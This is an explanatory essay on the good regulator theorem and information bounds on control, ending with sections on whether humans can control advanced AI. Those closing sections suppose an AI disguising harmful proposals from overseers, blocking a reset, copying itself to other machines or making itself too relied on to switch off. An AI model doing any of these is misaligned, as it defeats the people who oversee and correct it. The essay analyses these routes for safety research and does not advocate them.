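The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve, but does not describe what the best regulator is like. Conant and Ashby (1970) addressed this question in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. The title became a slogan, and they concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment, but their theorem is much narrower than either claim.

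The good regulator theorem concerns a system whose state S has a fixed probability distribution. A regulator is defined by the probabilities p(R|S) of its responses R in each state, and the outcome Z is a fixed function of R and S. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as small as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a deterministic function of the state, R = h(S).

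The proof depends on a lemma that an optimal regulator never randomizes between responses that lead to different outcomes. Suppose a room ends up warm in 50% of cases and cold in 30%, and the regulator can choose the outcome in the remaining 20%. If it tosses a coin in those cases, the probabilities are 60% warm and 40% cold, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it always chooses warm, they are 70% and 30%, and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. Moving probability towards the more likely outcome always lowers entropy, so a regulator that randomizes in this way cannot be optimal. It may still randomize between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded that as unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one response for each state.

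The theorem is weaker than the slogan. It does not apply to regulators that are good but not optimal, and Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, because they randomize needlessly.

"Model" also has a very weak meaning here, since any deterministic function of the state qualifies. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator that copies the state into its response counts as a model. A regulator that gives the same response in every state also counts, and it may be the simplest optimal regulator if that response always leads to the same outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses this case to argue that the theorem is about random variables and entropy rather than models.

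Finally, because the regulator's behaviour is written as p(R|S), it can respond to the exact state without inferring it. Many real regulators have less information. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance from those that sense only the resulting error. For example, a cow's brain can respond to a drop in blood temperature only after it has happened, so some variation in the outcome is unavoidable. Sensors in the skin detect cold air earlier and let the body generate heat before its temperature falls.

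### Two repairs

Wentworth first gave the regulator an input X that might reveal only part of the system's state, and replaced minimum entropy with maximum expected utility as the goal. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state given X and chosen its response from those probabilities alone. Wentworth was not sure that this also holds for minimum entropy, where the best response to one input can depend on the responses to others. The regulator need not actually make the calculation, because a lookup table from inputs to responses would work just as well.

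Wentworth added a memory and a second input to show that a regulator must hold something like a model. The regulator receives X, stores some information M about it, and then receives Y, which determines the decision it faces. Suppose it reads a barometer today and has to accept or refuse a bet on rain tomorrow. If the odds are known in advance, it needs to store only one bit, "accept" or "refuse". If the odds could be anything, it has to store the exact probability of rain, because any two different probabilities lead to different decisions at some odds. If it stores as little as possible, it will keep nothing else about the barometer reading.

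Wentworth proved this in general. M must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given X, under four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
- it receives information in stages and has to remember the earlier part;
- it stores the minimum that optimal decisions require;
- the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different distributions call for different choices in at least one of them.

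A real regulator may meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem also leaves open how the memory encodes the distribution.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of optimality in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They considered a deterministic agent and environment that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer specifies a "good set" of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the system never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that collection. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings, though the agent may forget some of what it has learned.

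A thermostat illustrates the construction. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The system then cycles through four joint states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, the heater switches off, and the belief changes to one that includes 21.

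This theorem covers every good regulator in its setting, including agents that see their environment only partly. However, the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and they may be trivial. For example, a doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute to it only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore rejected Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model.

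### Information and models

The Touchette–Lloyd bound gives the least information that any controller needs for a given entropy reduction. Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only optimal regulators and does not quantify the information they need. With eight disturbances and two responses, sixteen rules reach the minimum outcome entropy of 2 bits, because for each of the four settings of the last two bits the regulator can make the first bit end at either 0 or 1. All sixteen rules are deterministic, as the theorem requires, and in each the response carries exactly 1 bit about the disturbance, the least the bound allows. The regulator with the unreliable sensor is not optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the bound still shows that it needs at least 0.53 bits.

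Neither result shows that a controller contains an internal simulation of the system. The keep-or-flip controller could get its 1 bit of mutual information through a single wire from the sensor to the switch. A model in the ordinary sense could also be used to predict the effects of other actions.

The rules that read the first and second bits each gather 1 bit of information, but only the rule that reads the first bit reduces the entropy. That rule relies on knowledge of which bit the flip affects. An engineer or natural selection may have built this knowledge into the regulator's wiring, but the mutual information I(D;R) does not measure it. Conversely, a regulator with a perfect simulation of the whole table but no sensor would have no mutual information with the disturbance. In the eight-string example, it would do no better than a regulator that always keeps the string as it is.

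## What does the bound show about AI steering its environment, and about humans controlling AI?

Researchers can often observe what an AI system does more easily than they can interpret its internals. If strong steering required knowledge, they could infer from a system's effects alone that it had information about its environment. The Touchette–Lloyd bound supports this inference when the measure of steering is entropy reduction, but people also use "bits of optimization" for several other quantities.

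In 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defined optimization power as −log of the fraction of possible outcomes that a process would rank at least as high as the one it reached. A process that reaches the outcome it ranks highest among 32 has exerted 5 bits, but it may have no information about its surroundings. *Proof Explained*, a post from Dovetail Research, which studies the mathematics of agents, describes a system whose states are the 32 five-bit strings. One action always produces 00000, and every other action leaves the string unchanged. A blind controller that ranks 00000 highest exerts 5 bits by always taking the first action. The open-loop baseline B is also 5 bits, so no entropy reduction in this system could prove that a controller has information.

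### Entropy and utility

John Wentworth showed how entropy enters into the pursuit of a goal. Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x, a number for how desirable it is, and define a target distribution M(x) = 2^{u(x)}/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

E[u(X')] = log Z − H(X') − D(X'‖M).

The last term, D(X'‖M) = Σ p(x') log[p(x')/M(x')], is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the outcomes follow the target distribution exactly, and positive otherwise. Since Z is fixed, maximizing expected utility means minimizing the sum of the entropy and the divergence.

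The Touchette–Lloyd bound covers only the entropy. Suppose a warm room has a utility of 1 and a cold room a utility of 0, so M gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A room certain to be warm and a room certain to be cold both have zero entropy. Their divergences from M are 0.58 and 1.58 bits, and this 1-bit difference accounts for the entire difference in utility.

A similar bound for utility would be more useful. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* suggested looking for one as a research project, or extending the theorem to several time steps. Simply replacing entropy reduction with expected utility gain doesn't work, because no gain could then prove that a controller has information. The baseline would be the largest expected gain a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. An expected gain is an average over combinations of starting state and action, so it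 can't exceed the gain from the best single combination. A blind controller achieves that gain if the system always starts in that state and the controller always takes that action, so no sighted controller can beat the baseline. Entropy isn't an average of this kind, because mixing two different certain outcomes creates uncertainty that neither had alone.

### The guessing game

Dovetail's work on the theorem is part of an attempt to find out whether a system that reliably brings about a particular outcome must be modelling its environment. The bound gives a partial answer when rearranged as

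I(X;C) ≥ H(X) − H(X') − B.

An observer who knows the actuation rules can calculate B, estimate the two entropies and get a lower bound on the controller's information without looking inside the controller.

*Proof Explained* applies this to a guessing game. A computer picks a five-bit string, and a player names one. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to minimize the entropy of the output.

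The baseline for this game is 1 bit. Suppose a blind player always names 11111, and let q be the probability that the computer picks either 11111 or 00000. The guess sends both strings to 00000 and leaves the other 30 unchanged, so the entropy falls by q times the uncertainty about which of the two the computer picked. The reduction is at most 1 bit, which occurs when the computer picks only those two strings, equally often. Naming any other string gives the same maximum, except 00000, which has no effect.

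Now suppose that all 32 strings are equally likely, and the player sees the first four bits and guesses that the fifth is 1. The guess is right half the time, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83. This reduction of 2.17 bits exceeds the baseline by 1.17, so the player's guesses must carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string, and they carry 4 bits.

The observer can prove more by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, the same player is always right. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, which proves at least 3 bits of information. The table shows the results of both tests for players who see other numbers of bits and guess that the rest are 1s.

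| Bits the player sees | Output entropy with all 32 strings | Information proved with all 32 strings | Information proved with only the strings the player guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When all 32 strings are possible, a player who sees three bits reduces the entropy by less than the baseline, and so looks no better informed than a blind player. Finding no excess reduction therefore doesn't show that a controller lacks information.

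For the player who sees four bits, the result with all 32 strings is 2.83 bits too low. The loss term I(X';C) accounts for 1.89 of those bits, because the output partly reveals which string the player named. The other 0.94 bits arise because the baseline allows for a guess that removes a full bit by merging two strings, but this player's guesses remove only 0.06 bits that way on average. An observer who also sees the guesses can replace H(X') with H(X'|C), which raises the proven amount to 3.06 bits. But an observer with that much data could probably calculate the mutual information directly. In the earlier game where a wrong guess scrambles the string, B is 0, and the test with strings that end in 1 proves all 4 bits.

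Information about the string is useless to a player who doesn't know the rules, just as the wrong bit was useless to the regulator that read it. *Proof Explained* lists a theorem about knowledge of the rules as a goal for future work.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. They considered environments with n states and m actions, and assumed that every possible set of transition probabilities was equally likely in advance. An observer who sees an optimal deterministic policy for any non-constant reward then learns exactly n log m bits about the environment. A deterministic policy assigns one of the m actions to each of the n states, so specifying one takes n log m bits. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. That is a small part of a full description, because transition probabilities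 are real numbers and no finite number of bits can specify them all exactly. The result applies equally to a lookup table and to an agent that plans ahead.

### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth conjectured that observing one extra bit lets a system perform at most one extra bit of optimization. This resembles the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, but Wentworth measured optimization differently. In Wentworth's measure, a controller receives a randomly chosen goal and acts to bring it about. Its bits of optimization are the most information about the goal that a spectator could get from the outcome. The controller is like someone sending a message, with the world as the communication channel.

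The keep-or-flip controller fits the conjecture. When the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a blind controller performs 0 bits of optimization, while one that sees the bit can set it to the value the goal requires and so perform 1 bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender supplies a random 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs all zeros. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. A sender who has seen the password can transmit all million bits, a gain of about 20,000 bits of optimization per observed bit.

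The theorem still holds because choosing an outcome is different from reducing entropy. A blind sender's output is almost certain to be all zeros, so it already has very little entropy. The password lets the sender choose the output but doesn't make it more predictable.

In a variant of the example, knowing the password does reduce entropy. Suppose a computer's memory holds a million random bits. The right password replaces them with the sender's message, and a wrong one leaves them unchanged. A sender who has seen the password can write a fixed message, removing a million bits of entropy after observing only 50. The theorem still holds because its baseline covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is known in advance. In those cases, a sender who observes nothing could also remove a million bits, so the limit is 1,000,050 bits.

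An AI agent that learns a short password to a real computer system may gain far more influence than the password's length suggests, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound does not rule this out. Most of this influence comes from how people built the system, which the mutual information does not measure.

### Steering towards a goal

In August 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail generalized the theorem to controllers that aim at a goal, with help from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the proofs. The goal is a probability distribution g over outcomes, which can be concentrated on a single outcome or spread over several. For example, a good poker player needs to mix calls, raises and folds in the right proportions, because a predictable player would lose money.

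The controller's loss L is the divergence D(g‖p(x'|x)) between the goal and the outcomes that the controller produces from state x, averaged over starting states. If the goal is a single outcome, L is the average of log(1/s), where s is the probability of success from each state. Let L_blind be the lowest loss that any blind controller can achieve. The theorem has the form

I(X;C) ≥ L_blind − L − K√L,

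where K depends on the starting distribution. The correction term K√L disappears when the controller achieves its goal perfectly. For imperfect controllers, some correction of this order is unavoidable.

L_blind uses the same starting distribution as the controller under study, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's baseline ranges over all starting distributions. Sharing the distribution makes the comparison more natural and often more informative. The fellow also gave a procedure for calculating L_blind to any desired accuracy, provided every outcome in the goal is achievable.

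In one of the fellow's examples, an agent has to go outside when there is a 50% chance of rain. It can take an umbrella, leave the umbrella behind or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it goes out with the umbrella in rain or without it in dry weather. A blind agent can do no better than choose at random whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather, so L_blind is 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.01 bits. The correction is about 0.22 bits, so this agent must have at least 0.76 bits of information about the weather. An agent that always succeeds needs the full 1 bit.

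The original bound proves nothing in this case. A blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, so B is at least 1 bit. The agent that succeeds 99% of the time reduces the entropy by only 0.92 bits. The agent that stays at home scores better because entropy reduction doesn't measure whether an agent achieves its goal.

Under this loss, a sender who guesses Wentworth's 50-bit password at random delivers the intended message with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, which is a loss of 50 bits. A sender who knows the password has a loss of 0, so the theorem requires 50 bits of information, however long the message is. If optimization means raising the logarithm of the probability of success, each bit of optimization requires one bit of information.

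### Can humans control advanced AI?

The bound also appears in a debate where humans are the controllers and AI is the system they control. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Yampolskiy argued that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. The paper, published in a journal in 2022, focuses on what Yampolskiy considered the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. It sets a high standard by requiring safety and control with complete certainty. Yampolskiy accepted that an AI with limited capability and autonomy could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

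One of the arguments in Yampolskiy's paper is a paradox in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether or not it obeys. As further evidence, Yampolskiy gathered impossibility results from many fields and quoted Touchette and Lloyd's summary of their theorem alongside Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem. According to Yampolskiy, control theory applies even to a superintelligence because designers could divide any controlled system into a decision-maker and an external regulator.

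Yampolskiy did not derive uncontrollability from the bound, and nobody could without adding premises. The bound sets the minimum information that control requires, but it allows perfect control, which the keep-or-flip controller achieves with a perfect sensor. An impossibility argument would have to show that people need to remove more entropy than B + I(X;C), and B depends on the actions available to them.

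The clearest example is a reset that returns a machine to the same state from any other. It can remove all of the machine's entropy without any information about its state. For a machine with a billion bits of memory, B is a billion bits. A more complicated machine may have more entropy, but B rises with it as long as the reset still works. The same is true under Ashby's law. The reset is a column in his table with the same outcome in every row, so a regulator can use it against any number of disturbances. The claim that overseers need as much variety as the AI they oversee is therefore false when they have a working reset.

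Yampolskiy also argued that people cannot model a superintelligence, and Ashby had shown that successful control requires a model. But in Conant and Ashby's weak sense of "model", someone who always presses the reset button has a model of the AI without understanding it at all.

Another problem with the inference is that safety does not require low entropy. Suppose an AI proposes one of 1,024 equally likely actions, a quarter of them harmful, and overseers can block any proposal.

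| Overseers' rule | Information needed per proposal | Entropy of the result | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 bits | 10 bits | 25% of the time |
| Block everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | Never |
| Block only harmful proposals | 0.81 bits | 8 bits | Never |

Blocking only the harmful proposals is safe and useful, and it leaves most of the entropy in place. An AI that took the same harmful action every time would have zero entropy. The overseers need 0.81 bits per proposal to tell harmful from harmless, compared with the 10 bits needed to specify the proposal itself.

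Those 0.81 bits could still be very hard to obtain. Mutual information does not measure how much skill or computation it takes to recognize a harmful proposal. If the AI could disguise harmful proposals perfectly, the overseers would have no information about which ones to block, so they would have to block everything or accept some harm. That would seriously hinder control, but the argument for it would rest on the AI's ability to deceive.

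A defender of Yampolskiy's inference could reasonably reply that a reset is a poor substitute for control, because people want AI to do useful work, and directing a running system takes more information than switching it off. The bound can be restrictive in that case. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions a minute, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and overseers can only reverse individual decisions. Reversal is one-to-one, so B is 0, and the overseers need about 81 bits of information a minute to correct every mistake. If each decision were as likely to be wrong as right, they would need 1,000 bits a minute.

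However, these figures depend on how unpredictable the mistakes are, and greater intelligence could make the mistakes more or less predictable. The controller in the theorem can also include automated monitors, so human reading speed isn't necessarily the limit. It becomes the limit if people can't trust the monitors, which is a separate question.

The defender could also reply that the reset may not be available. An AI might block it or copy itself to other machines, or a hospital might depend on the AI too heavily to switch it off. Even a successful reset would not undo the effects of an email the AI had already sent. If the controlled system includes the outside world as well as the machine, B may be much smaller than the machine's memory suggests. But the theorem takes the actuation rules as given, so it can't show whether an AI could resist a reset. That depends on how engineers build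 the AI and what access people give it.
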